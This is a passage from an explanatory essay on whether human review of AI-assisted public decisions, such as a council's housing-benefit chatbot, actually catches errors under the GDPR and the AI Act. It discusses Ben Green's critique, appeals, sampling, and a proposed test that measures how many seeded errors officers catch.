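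By getting involved early, the regulator can still protect people in ways that reviewers of single outputs can't. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that users' AI agents could read. The people who wrote to those users would probably never have known that their messages were used for training. The change protects all of them if the companies keep their word, but outsiders can't easily check because the DPC did not name the companies.

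### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government use of algorithms, published the best-known critique of such rules in 2022. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. The promise of human oversight also makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff.

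The later experiments with AI-drafted medical replies and biased hiring advice support the first point. The three European provisions demand more of reviewers than Green's critique might suggest, since they or the official guidance on them call for authority, competence and attention to the facts. But none of them sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or explains how to measure it. An organisation could train its reviewers, give them an override button and record their names without knowing whether they find any errors.

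Human review can also shift blame onto the reviewer. If an officer with seven and a half minutes per file approves a wrong refusal, the council can say that a person checked it, even though the officer did not choose the chatbot or set the workload. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

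Experts without authority can't correct a system either. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* goes further and argues that human oversight may make matters worse for the people affected unless organisations continually and rigorously assess whether it works. This could happen if the council accepted a less accurate chatbot because it expected its officers to catch the mistakes.

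### Accountability, appeals and proof

One reply is that a reviewer does more than catch errors. Claimants need someone who can explain a decision and has the power to change it, and a chatbot can't be held accountable for its recommendation. The GDPR also makes the organisation legally responsible, so a claimant can seek compensation from the council even if an officer made the mistake. Managers can still blame the officer internally, so the EDPS recommends that organisations investigate the causes of a failure throughout the system instead of looking for a scapegoat.

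A right of appeal is also valuable because claimants know things that the file doesn't contain. For instance, a claimant may show that a payment in the tax records was one-off redundancy pay and not a monthly wage. An appeal gives the second reviewer a specific reason to doubt the first decision, which makes any error much easier to find than it would be among routine approvals.

But many people don't appeal, and hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their favour. Suppose 100 wrong refusals and 100 wrong awards remain each year after the officers' review. If one in five wrongly refused claimants appeals, and every appeal succeeds, the appeals correct 20 of the 200 errors. The council would still have to sample its decisions to find the rest. The EDPS suggests, for example, checking 10% of the records, with both favourable and unfavourable outcomes included.

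The most convincing way to reply to Green is to accept much of his objection. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it, show evidence that its plan for human oversight works, and obtain public approval. The AI Act moves a little in this direction. From December 2027, public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before first using it. They must also describe how people will oversee the system, but a description doesn't show whether the oversight works.

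The council could run one with closed claims. It could take 1,000 old files whose correct results it has confirmed, attach a wrong recommendation to 50 of them and give its officers the normal time to review each file. If they caught 45 of the 50, the estimated catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The council should also count how many correct recommendations the officers wrongly changed, and compare the results with those of officers working without the chatbot. If the chatbot needed constant correction, the EDPS would advise fixing it before use, because oversight cannot replace sound design.

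A good result would apply only to the system and working conditions the council had tested. The chatbot's supplier might replace the model a month later, or the council might raise the officers' workload. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that evidence from one use of a general-purpose model is of little help in judging another use, and recommends that police forces pause their use of such models until there is adequate evidence. The argument is weaker for housing benefit amounts, which the council can usually check against the rules, than for summaries of a claimant's circumstances, which have no single correct version.
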